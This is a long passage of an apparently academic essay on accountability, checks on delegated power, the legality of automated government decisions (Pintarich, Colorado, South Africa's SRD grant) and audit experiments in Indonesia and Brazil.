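The Constitution that Hamilton was defending contains both accountability mechanisms and checks and balances. As Grant and Keohane define them, checks and balances prevent an actor from overstepping its limits by requiring other actors with different institutional interests to cooperate before a decision has authority. Accountability mechanisms operate afterwards, by exposing, judging and sanctioning what the actor did. The president's veto over legislation is a check, and impeachment is an accountability mechanism. Requiring the benefits office to get a judge's approval before it stopped any payment would be a check, whereas a tribunal that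 hears the claimant's appeal holds the office to account.

A state that fears its neighbour's army may behave cautiously, but it is not accountable to the neighbour. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability exists only where people generally recognise both the standard and the forum's authority to apply it.

Hamilton's argument implies that checks can weaken accountability, because every extra person who must agree to a decision is another person to blame for it. If two officers have to approve each stopped payment, each can say he relied on the other. The second approval may still prevent enough mistakes to be worthwhile, but the office then needs a record of what each officer examined.

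Bovens connects accountability with the same tradition in what he calls the constitutional perspective, which he traces to Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists. He also assesses accountability arrangements from a democratic perspective, by whether they help voters and parliament control the executive, and from a learning perspective, by whether they help officials do better. From the constitutional perspective, he assesses how far an arrangement curbs the abuse of executive power, including whether the forum has enough investigative power to uncover corruption or mismanagement and whether the available sanctions are strong enough to prevent it.

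From this perspective, the remedy is to set up independent institutions, such as courts and audit offices, alongside voters and parliament. Bovens calls these "checks and balances" too, but many of them demand an account only after the fact, so they are accountability mechanisms in Grant and Keohane's terms.

An arrangement can pass the constitutional test but do badly on the democratic one. Bovens's example is the European Union's agencies, which the Court of Justice, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office increasingly scrutinise, but whose links to elected bodies are very indirect. The two tests can also conflict. A court that strikes down a statute curbs the legislature's power but overrides people the voters elected. The argument of this section is constitutional because it concerns whether officials abuse their powers. A country could prevent such abuse very well even if most voters disliked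 its policies.

Bovens also warns that too much emphasis on integrity and corruption control can make an organisation so preoccupied with procedure that it stops thinking about its results.

### Whose wishes count, and how far

Grant and Keohane distinguish four models of accountability by who has the right to hold the powerful to account and how much discretion the powerful should have.

| | Accountable to the people they affect (participation) | Accountable to those who gave them the power (delegation) |
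|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Direct democracy: they do what the people instructed them to do | Principal-agent: they act as faithful agents of their principals |
| Authorities with discretion | Populist: they produce results that the people approve of, and the people give them more power | Trustee: they faithfully perform the duties of their office |

The participation models assume that people know and care about their own interests more than anyone else does, and conclude that each person should have an equal say in collective decisions. Direct democracy comes closest to this ideal. Where it is impractical, its supporters favour referendums, term limits and representatives who resemble their constituents. In the populist model, a leader or party claims to speak for the whole people against special interests, and elections serve as referendums on how well that leader or party has done.

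In the delegation models, power is legitimate only if somebody authorised it and only while it serves its original purposes. Grant and Keohane point out that people who delegate a decision can judge it without having taken part in it, an advantage of delegation that writers often overlook. A citizen who voted for a disastrous policy in an assembly is badly placed to condemn it, and when everyone decided, it is unclear whom to blame.

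The difference between the principal-agent and trustee models matters most for this argument. Under the principal-agent model, which the economic models of the previous section assume, an agent fails whenever it departs from what the principal would do in its place. Under the trustee model, an official can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it fell within the office's jurisdiction and served the office's purposes.

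Judges show why the principal-agent model does not fit every office. A government gives power to the judges it appoints, but not so that they will carry out its will. Grant and Keohane suggest that judges even have a duty to resist the wishes of those who empowered them, if following those wishes would mean bending or violating the law. A judge who rules against the government that appointed her may therefore be an excellent trustee, even though she is a bad agent under the principal-agent model. An officer can also abuse his power while serving his principal faithfully, for example by cutting off a newspaper's informant because the minister asked him to.

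The World Bank illustrates the conflict between the columns of the table. According to Grant and Keohane, senior Bank officials who severely antagonise the United States government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. They remark that this is how the delegation model should work, since governments created and fund the Bank. But the Bank also advocates "empowerment" of poor people as a way to make public services more accountable. The same reasoning could apply to the Bank itself, and a Bank that answered to the poor would sometimes have to displease the US Treasury Secretary. In democratic countries, elections mostly hide this conflict, because voters both delegate power and live under it.

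Such resignations make the Bank's power less arbitrary only if the officials who left had neglected the Bank's purposes, rather than just annoyed its most powerful member.

### Control by the people or control by rules

Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett are civic republicans, philosophers who define freedom as the absence of domination. In their sense, a person is dominated if somebody else has arbitrary power over them, however gently that power is used. The two disagree about what makes power arbitrary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. Pettit thinks power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly. Lovett thinks it is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it.

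Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her the key that evening, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and must answer to her. Similarly, a state's power over its citizens is not arbitrary if they have an equal share in controlling it.

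Elections alone do not give citizens that control, on Pettit's view. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so courts and agencies will always have discretion, and citizens need an effective opportunity to contest what they do with it. This has three requirements:

- Decision-makers must give reasons, and the public must be able to debate them. An agency may not simply announce what its experts concluded.
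- The opportunity to object must be equally open to every person and group.
- There must be impartial forums that hear the objections.

Pettit (2005) observes in *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International* that few people would call a country democratic if it held faultless elections but did not ensure independent courts.

In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett presents his conception as a departure from the main one. His conception roughly equates freedom from domination with an extended version of the rule of law. The rules must keep working when circumstances change, so a rule that the benefits office follows only while it has a conscientious director does not count.

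Suppose the office applies detailed published rules, and inspectors reliably punish every departure from them, but claimants have no vote and no right of appeal. Pettit would consider the office's power arbitrary, but Lovett would not. Now suppose an assembly of all claimants decides each case by majority vote, with no rules. Lovett would call the assembly's power arbitrary even though every claimant has an equal share of control. Pettit would probably object as well, because the losing claimant gets no reasons and cannot contest the result. The two philosophers therefore disagree more about whether strict rules are enough than about majority rule.

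*What is arbitrary power?* criticises both Lovett's and Pettit's accounts. If a rule such as "expel minority students" were public and reliably enforced, Lovett would have to accept that it involves no domination. He could reply that the rule is wrong for other reasons, but most republicans treat non-domination as the core of justice, so it would be odd to say that such a rule achieves it. Against Pettit, the article points out that Andrea's control lasts only as long as her friend cares about their relationship. Likewise, a government that listens to its citizens because it fears a revolt could stop listening once it decided they were too timid to rebel.

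Pettit's standard is more demanding than Lovett's, and it is safer to adopt because the people a rule protects are less likely than inspectors to lose interest in it. Neither philosopher uses "arbitrary" to mean unjust, so power can meet both standards and still do harm.

### When the principal is arbitrary

If a minister gives the benefits office capricious orders and punishes it for disobeying them, holding the office to account only moves arbitrary power from the office to the minister. Lechterman gives the extreme example of officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime, and who are in many respects highly accountable. Effective monitoring makes the problem worse, because the threat of dismissal deters officers from disobeying unlawful orders as effectively as it deters them from taking bribes.

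The best reply relies on the trustee model, in which the office owes the minister an account of how it performed its legal duties, and the minister's wishes matter only as far as the law allows. Both the office and the minister must also answer to courts that the minister does not control. Without such courts, the objection is correct, and making officials more accountable to the principal may only make them serve a tyrant more effectively.

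### People without standing

Standing is the right to bring a complaint before a forum. A claimant who loses her payment may have no standing, and if the minister is content with the office, perhaps nobody else will ask about her case.

Grant and Keohane show that letting everyone affected by a decision hold the decision-maker to account would give too many people a claim to take part. Anyone who buys petrol could demand a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and anyone who pays interest could demand a part in the Federal Reserve's. Within a country, the people subject to its laws form a fairly clear public, but the world as a whole has no equivalent.

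This difficulty mainly affects the right to help make a policy. It is much easier to say who should have the right to challenge a decision about a particular person. An office that stops a payment knows who was receiving it, and letting that person appeal does not commit Parliament to consulting everyone a policy might indirectly affect.

Wider effects are harder to deal with. Grant and Keohane suggest procedures in which an organisation publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, though on Bovens's definition this is participation, not accountability. Public criticism can also help people who have no legal forum. In the late 1990s, activists condemned Nike for using contractors whose workers faced miserable conditions, although the company had not necessarily broken any law. But Grant and Keohane judge that such pressure constrains well-known consumer brands more than anonymous firms.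 The protection people get from public criticism therefore depends on whether the company that harmed them has a reputation to lose.

### Review after the harm

A tribunal that restores a claimant's payments cannot easily give her back the flat she lost while she waited. Because accountability mechanisms operate after the fact, they may seem to compensate people for arbitrary decisions rather than protect them.

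Grant and Keohane answer that agents who anticipate sanctions may be deterred from abusing their power. Some forums also ask for an account before the agent acts. Bovens mentions ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels, and may have to change it if the committee is unconvinced. He cites the Danish committee on European affairs as a very active example.

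Anticipating sanctions restrains only agents who know they are doing something questionable. An officer who honestly misreads the law expects no sanction, and software can repeat the same misreading in thousands of cases before anyone reviews the first. For mistakes that nobody can undo, accountability must be combined with checks that apply beforehand. For example, the law could require the office to keep paying a claimant until a tribunal has heard her appeal, so that she does not lose her home while she waits.

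### Who holds the forum to account

A tribunal that can overrule the benefits office but answers to nobody has arbitrary power of its own. A second tribunal could supervise the first, but it would then need a third to supervise it, and so on.

The American founders faced this problem when they chose a court for impeachments. Such a court can ruin the most distinguished people in the country. The essay on the subject in Teaching American History's edition of *The Federalist* gives this "awful discretion" as a reason not to entrust impeachments to a small number of people, and so to prefer the Senate to the Supreme Court. A larger forum is harder to corrupt, but its members can still all make the same mistake or belong to the same party.

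A better solution is to arrange forums in a circle, so that each is checked by another. Pettit (2024) describes the Roman republic as "polycentric", with many centres of power and many channels for controlling it, and considers Australia a modern example. In such a system an auditor can examine the office, a court can review the auditor, and parliament can change the law that the court applies. Voters can replace the members of parliament, whose spending the auditor also examines, so nobody has the final word on everything. Many forums also have limited powers. Ombudsmen, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings, so a biased one cannot do much damage without parliament's help.

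Pettit approves of Rome's practice of giving every office several holders, whom the people could set against one another. Hamilton found many harmful quarrels between the two consuls and no particular advantage in having two. The disagreement is partly about which roles several people should share. Hamilton objected to dividing a single executive decision among several people, but he was happy to have a large legislature. Several forums can question one identifiable official without obscuring who made the decision.

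But Hamilton also warned that the members of a small group can easily combine, and are then more dangerous than one person. Half a dozen forums whose members all owe their posts to the same party may be little better than a single forum. The circular arrangement works only if the forums are independent enough to disagree.

### Standards from elsewhere

Lechterman argues that accountability mainly serves to verify that people comply with principles already settled, and cannot supply those principles. He imagines a credit-rating algorithm, designed with good intentions, that widens access to credit and reduces defaults but treats certain people unfairly. Whoever holds the designers to account cannot judge them without knowing how much weight to give to their intentions, the overall results and the treatment of individuals. Having many competing standards does not help, because people can choose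 whichever burdens them least.

This objection is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. Delegation usually supplies at least one standard, the mandate. A tribunal doesn't need a complete theory of justice to find that the benefits office punished a critic. Lechterman himself adds that people already agree widely about basic rights. He also says that accounts are useful even while people disagree about other standards, because they expose problems and help people refine the rules.

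A forum that refines the rules as it goes along may, however, punish an official for breaking a standard it invented after the event. The official could not have known what to do, so on Lovett's view the forum's own power would be arbitrary. The forum can avoid this by announcing the new standard and applying it only to future cases.

### The conditions under which the argument holds

The objections leave a narrower conclusion than the original one. Accountability makes a delegated power less arbitrary, though not necessarily more just, to the extent that it meets these conditions:

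- The mandate states the scope and purpose of the power clearly enough for a forum to recognise an abuse, and the principal cannot change it by private instruction.
- The forum can obtain information about what the agent did, and about who decided it, without relying entirely on the agent's word.
- The agent must give reasons that refer to the mandate and that others can test, and the forum must judge the agent by the mandate too.
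- People subject to a decision have standing to challenge it before a forum that is independent of both the agent and the principal, and that other institutions can hold to account in turn.
- The consequences include reversing the decision, and they make misuse cost the agent more than it gains. Where nobody could repair the harm, a check applies before the agent acts.

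## The limits of a mandate, and whether a power may be passed to a machine

In public law, statutes set most of the limits of a mandate, and judges have added doctrines, developed for human officials, about who may use a power and how. When courts apply these doctrines to software, the result depends largely on whether they treat the software as a tool that helps an official decide, a delegate that decides in the official's place, or a rule that settles cases in advance.

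### Acting beyond the power

A public body acts *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, when it does something the law does not authorise or uses a power for an unauthorised purpose. A court can set the act aside. If the law lets the benefits office stop payments only for missed appointments, the office may not stop one because a form arrived late, whether an officer or a program makes the decision. The program is only the office's tool, so a fault in it gives the office no defence.

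A power that depends on somebody's judgement is harder to automate. Suppose the office may stop a payment only if it is "satisfied" that the claimant had no reasonable excuse. A program that never checks for excuses cannot meet that condition, even if most of the claimants it penalises had no such excuse. Australia's system for job seekers failed in a similar way, because nobody weighed people's individual circumstances before the system cancelled their payments.

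### Passing a power on

The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that a delegate may not delegate further. If Parliament gives a power to a benefits office, perhaps because it trusts the office's staff, the office may not hand that power to a contractor Parliament never considered. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1956), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a dock worker's dismissal void because the board with the statutory power to discipline him had left the decision to a committee. The maxim is only a presumption about what the legislature intended, and a statute can displace it by allowing further delegation.

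The maxim that a delegate may not delegate would make government impossible if applied strictly, because statutes give ministers thousands of decisions a day, and they could not read all the files. The English courts addressed this in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The government had requisitioned a food factory during the war, and the company complained that an official had made the decision instead of the minister. Lord Greene held that when a responsible official acts under a minister's authority, the official's decision is the minister's own, so the official is not a delegate and the maxim does not apply. He added that the minister must answer to Parliament for the decision, and for giving important work to somebody too junior to do it competently.

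The *Carltona* doctrine may not cover software, because Lord Greene had in mind officials who exercise judgement and whom a minister can question and discipline. The argument for covering it is that a minister can answer to Parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. A department is safer saying that an official made the decision with the software's help, since the software is then a tool and the doctrine covers the official. That claim becomes less believable as the official does less. If the official only starts a program that processes ten thousand cases overnight, the program is doing a delegate's work, although it cannot hold office or be formally appointed.

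Automation may also hide a human delegate. If the company that built the benefits office's software chose the score at which a payment stops, the office has let a contractor exercise part of its discretion. The maxim applies to that contractor whether or not the software itself counts as a delegate.

### How much a legislature may hand over

The United States Constitution also limits what Congress can delegate, because it gives legislative power to Congress. Under a test from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The test is lenient. The only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down legislation for failing it was 1935, and the Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest".

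The Court kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. It also rejected the argument that the Federal Communications Commission had handed its power to the private company that administers the fund. The company advised, the Court reasoned, and the commission made the final decisions. An agency could defend its use of software the same way, if its officials actually make the final decisions.

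Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American law can accommodate machine learning without much change, even where an algorithm makes the decision. Their argument about delegation is roughly as follows:

1. A machine-learning algorithm needs a goal in mathematical form, such as the lowest possible number of wrong payments. An agency therefore has to specify what it wants more precisely than Congress usually does, so the intelligible-principle test should cause no trouble.
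2. Courts distrust delegation to private parties mainly because those parties may serve their own interests. An algorithm has none.
3. Agencies already rely on instruments. An inspector can penalise a firm for storing food at too high a temperature without explaining how a thermometer works, as long as the thermometer is accurate.

They reach a similar conclusion about due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Courts weigh what the individual stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden on the government, so an algorithm that costs less than officials and makes fewer mistakes should do well on that test.

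The thermometer comparison works best for facts that somebody can check independently. Inspectors with good thermometers will agree about the temperature of a fridge, but careful officers may disagree about whether a sick child is a reasonable excuse. An agency could test its model against past decisions, but this would only show whether the model decides as the officers did, including where they were wrong.

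Someone also has to choose the mathematical goal. If Congress writes "reasonable excuse" and an engineer decides that wrongly stopping one payment is as bad as wrongly continuing three, the goal is precise, but Congress did not choose it. Although an algorithm has no interests of its own, the people who set its goal may have interests, such as staying within budget.

Coglianese and Lehr say that legality is only one test of whether an agency should use an algorithm. Since they wrote, the Supreme Court has also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency that builds its reading into software can no longer expect a court to accept that reading just because it is reasonable.

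### Policies that leave no room for exceptions

A body with discretion must use it. In English law, a body "fetters" its discretion if its policy is so rigid that it will not consider exceptions. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The board gave grants to firms that bought new equipment, but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The company lost because the board had been willing to hear its arguments. Lord Reid said that a large authority may have a policy precise enough to call a rule, as long as the authority will listen to anyone with something new to say.

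Under this doctrine, a fixed program counts as a rule. The benefits office may lawfully use one to sort cases if a claimant with an unusual excuse can reach an officer who can depart from the result. The office fetters its discretion if the online form has no space for the excuse, or if the officer cannot change the outcome in the system. A statistical score can have the same effect if officers treat a certain number as final. An AI agent that reads the claimant's letter and can make an exception is less rigid than either, but it is more clearly a delegate, so an office that uses one may comply with the rule against fettering but break the rule against further delegation.

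### Whether a machine's output is a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether the tax office had made a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer system produced a letter, which the officer did not read before it went out. The letter said that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included an estimate of the interest.

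Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only part of the remaining interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use that power again.

Two of the three judges ruled against him. They agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority admitted the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

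Justice Kerr dissented. He objected that the majority had taken its test from a case about when a tribunal's decision became final, in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the matter. He wrote that computers already make complex decisions without human mental processes, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have considered whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. In his view the case was no different from one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. He also doubted that cases like this one would stay rare.

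In October 2018, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear Pintarich's appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

The ruling is narrower than it may appear, because the template was not a system for deciding whether to waive interest, and the majority accepted that its general test might not suit every issue. But if a court did apply the test to a program that cancels benefits without human involvement, it might find that nobody had made a decision. The claimant could then argue that the cancellation had no legal effect, but her payments would still have stopped, and she might have no "decision" to challenge under the Australian statute on judicial review. *Deliberation and automation*, an article that uses *Pintarich* as its case study, argues for a flexible and modern reading of "decision" in that statute.

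Kerr's approach is also better for accountability. The recipient, the bank and the court can all read a letter, whereas evidence of what an officer was thinking comes mostly from the officer. Under the majority's test, an agency can sometimes avoid being bound by its own letter if it shows that its staff did not think about what they were sending.

### Laws that treat the output as an official's decision

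A legislature can avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Kerr mentioned one such provision, section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. Three others differ in what they require of the people behind the computer:

- Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions under his or her control. The law then treats each result as the department head's own decision.
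- Australia's Migration Act 1958 has a similar rule for the immigration minister. If the program was not working correctly, the minister may replace its decision, but only with one that is more favourable to the applicant.
- Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State, if an officer is responsible for its operation.

Under these provisions, software is no longer an unauthorised delegate, and a claimant knows whose decision to challenge. The British provision is the most specific about responsibility, because it requires an officer to be responsible for the computer. Of the three, only the migration provision deals directly with malfunctions.

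A provision that deems a computer's decision to be the department head's does not guarantee that the decision is lawful. Suppose another section of the same Act requires the department head to be "satisfied" that a claimant had no reasonable excuse. If the deeming provision also treats the department head as satisfied, the legislature has removed the need for anyone to consider excuses, perhaps without noticing. If it doesn't, the department head has made an unlawful decision. A court would have to decide which the legislature meant.

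Australia has moved slowly towards a more general law. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that used automation to raise welfare debts, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions for which computer programs use personal information. A claimant may learn from this that a program was involved, but whether the office had the power to use it still depends on the particular statute the office acted under.

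### How programming can change the rules

Even where a statute allows a computer to decide, the program may apply rules that differ from the law. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how this happened in Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.

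No legislator or official had voted for those limits. Programmers who translate a statute into code simplify it, misread it or fill its gaps. Citron pointed out that American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, while in an individual case they must give the person notice and a chance to be heard. A coding choice applies to everyone, as a rule does, but takes effect through individual cases, and can escape both safeguards. She recommended that agencies not automate policies that have not gone through rulemaking.

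The mistakes in Colorado changed who received benefits, but software can also change how officials reason. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) discusses eCAT, a tool that examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use when they first decide a disability claim. eCAT takes examiners through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, then generates the official explanation of the decision. Judges who later review the claim rely on that explanation.

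When the agency introduced version 9.0, it changed the tool so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. That rule concerns people who can still do heavy work. The agency did not change the regulation itself. Talbert worries that a court reading the file would see no sign of the missing line of reasoning, and would have no reason to ask whether the examiner had rejected it or the software had blocked it.

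The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was trying to prevent a mistake. If examiners had been misapplying the rule, the new setting may have brought their decisions closer to the law. eCAT would then be good evidence that an agency can change officials' reasoning through a setting, but weak evidence that this setting changed the mandate.

Talbert admits that his other example is stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a risk assessment tool to recommend whether to detain or release people, then removed "release" from the possible recommendations without formal rulemaking. According to one study he cites, the change cut releases by half.

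Not every change to a form should require public consultation, and American law exempts rules about an agency's internal procedure. Talbert would therefore require an agency to disclose and assess a design only when officials must use the system in decisions about legally protected interests, the system limits the legally permissible lines of reasoning across cases, and it shapes the record that courts review. The last condition seems too narrow. If Colorado's system had kept perfect records of its 900 errors, a court might have found them sooner, but they would still have needed correcting.

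### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without an income. It was worth R350 a month and is now worth R370, or about US$23. From the beginning, the South African Social Security Agency checked applicants against government databases, such as those of the tax service and the Unemployment Insurance Fund. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, the unemployment database alone accounted for 2.1 million of the 3.3 million early rejections. The agency later said up to 85 per cent of those 2.1 million might have been wrong, or almost 1.8 million people.

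New regulations in April 2022 restricted applications to an online form and added a monthly check of the applicant's bank account. The check counted money paid into the account, whatever the reason for the deposit, and overrode the databases if they conflicted. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral and loses the grant because the system treats the money as income. Applicants could appeal online, but they could not submit new evidence to explain such a deposit.

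The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that applications fell from over 15.8 million in March 2022 to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives a steeper fall, from 16 million to 5.6 million, but it compares the number of people who benefited early on with the number approved in April 2022.

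The fall had causes other than software. The government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and required everybody to apply again. After it raised the limit to R624 in August 2022, the number of people paid recovered to about 7.5 million by October. The figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to the bank check and how much to the other changes.

Two civil society organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations. The National Treasury replied that a grant this large needs protection against fraud, that no other method could check people's means as reliably, and that a wider appeal process could correct mistakes. It also warned that excluding irregular payments from "income" could raise the grant's cost to R60 billion a year.

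On 23 January 2025 Judge Twala ruled for the organisations on most points. He held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work or investments, and that "financial support" means support to which the person has a right, so a gift or a one-off deposit is neither. The bank check therefore measured something other than the income and financial support that were relevant under the regulations. He accepted that the government could ask applicants about all the money they had received, as long as it then excluded what did not count.

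The judge called the bank check irrational and arbitrary, and found the database checks unreasonable because the government knew the records were out of date. The purpose of the law was to support people who could not support themselves, but he found that the government was using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money, which the Treasury had denied. That finding falls under the older doctrine of improper purpose, though he based the ruling mainly on the constitutional rights to equality and social security.

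Unlike Colorado's programmers, the South African agency had express authority in the regulations for its checks. A deeming provision would not have saved the checks, since the dispute was about what the government had the computer measure, and why. The judge did not think leaving matters to officials was enough either, because the regulations gave no proper method for resolving conflicts between the two checks and so left officials with unfettered discretion.

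The High Court of South Africa gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, supported the challenge as a friend of the court, relying partly on section 71 of the country's data protection act, which limits purely automated decisions. The judges reserved their decision. The Department of Social Development was still waiting for the ruling when it later briefed a parliamentary committee on its proposed Basic Income Support policy, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people were then receiving the grant. An appeal ordinarily suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the agency can keep using the checks until the judges rule, unless a court directs otherwise.

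## Records, audits and complaints: how a forum learns what was done

The judge in the South African grant case could assess the bank check because the government had set it out in published regulations. Forums usually have more trouble finding out what an agent did, and the agent often holds most of the evidence.

### Inspections and complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways for the US Congress to monitor government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for misconduct itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the article. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain about them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress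 sensibly preferred fire alarms, which took less effort and drew its attention to problems that voters cared about. They were responding to critics who saw the shortage of police patrols as a sign that Congress was neglecting its job.

Patrols often miss rare faults because inspectors can look at only a sample. Suppose the benefits office stops 50,000 payments a year and an auditor reads 500 of the files, chosen at random. If a fault affected 20 of the claimants, the auditor has about an 82 per cent chance of missing all of them. An inspector who relies on files also misses whatever the files leave out, so an officer who ticks "evidence considered" without opening the medical letter will pass.

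Complaints reveal a harm only if somebody notices it, knows where to complain and thinks it worth the trouble. Claimants rarely complain that the office has paid them too much, so a forum that relies on complaints learns more about wrong refusals than about wrong awards. People may also keep quiet if they fear retaliation or have each lost only a little.

### Road building in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested both kinds of monitoring in a randomised experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of these projects. Before building began, some randomly chosen villages were told that auditors would certainly visit and read out their findings at a public meeting.

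Olken measured the missing money separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten core samples from each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the resulting estimate of the road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand and gravel is always lost during construction, so his team also built four short test roads to find out how much loss was normal.

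In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 per cent of spending on the main items in the road was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected one. Olken puts the overall effect at about eight percentage points, a cut of nearly a third. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since one of his estimates for the road alone is only 4.8 points and not statistically significant. An earlier visit by auditors during construction made no significant difference, which suggests that the threat of an audit accounted for most of the reduction.

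Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. Auditors found faults in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and would not have proved theft in court. So although the chance of an audit had risen to 1, the chance of being caught and sanctioned, which is p in the compliance condition b ≤ p × S, was still much lower. Olken also found that the audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, with missing spending falling to about 6 per cent in those villages.

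The auditors did not check who had been hired, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than elsewhere. Olken could not rule out an innocent explanation, such as officials wanting workers they trusted, but he thought it more likely that they had partly switched to a form of corruption that the audits did not cover.

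Olken tested monitoring by the villagers themselves at the meetings where project officials had to account for the money. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend such a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally controls the invitations. Olken had 300 or 500 invitations distributed in some villages. In others he added an anonymous comment form to the invitations, and an enumerator read out a summary of the replies at the meeting.

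Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. But the estimated reduction in missing money was only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which Olken could not distinguish from zero. Even with the forms, very few meetings led to serious action, such as demanding money back or asking for an outside audit.

The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up far more of the cost. Villagers seem to have known more about the missing materials than about the missing wages, so ignorance does not explain the difference. Olken argues that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, while everyone left complaints about thin gravel to someone else. The comment forms reduced missing money only when schools distributed them, which prevented village officials from passing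 them to their supporters.

The average may hide a larger effect in villages without an audit. In *Monitoring Corruption*, a later working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in those villages, but not in audited ones. They argue that people may stop monitoring when they think an effective auditor is doing it for them. If so, a forum that adds inspections should not assume that complaints will continue as before.

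### Brazil's audit lottery

The lottery audits that Ferraz and Finan used to compare Brazilian mayors began in 2003, and by February 2015 the federal government had carried out 2,241 of them in 1,949 municipalities. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) examined whether an audit has a lasting effect by comparing municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before. The lottery gave both groups the same chance of selection, so the earlier audit was the only systematic difference between them.

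Corruption was 8 per cent lower in Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before, and legal action against corruption was 20 per cent more likely. This 8 per cent is not comparable with Olken's eight percentage points, because Olken measured the effect of officials knowing that an audit was coming, whereas the Brazilian mayors faced the same risk of audit whether or not they had been audited before.

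Avis and colleagues think mayors were unsure of that risk and revised their estimates after seeing an audit, since a past audit should have taught them nothing about a risk they already knew exactly. They also found that an audit in one municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in neighbouring ones with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about it. In their model, fear of legal consequences explains 72 per cent of the reduction, though this figure depends on assumptions about how mayors think.

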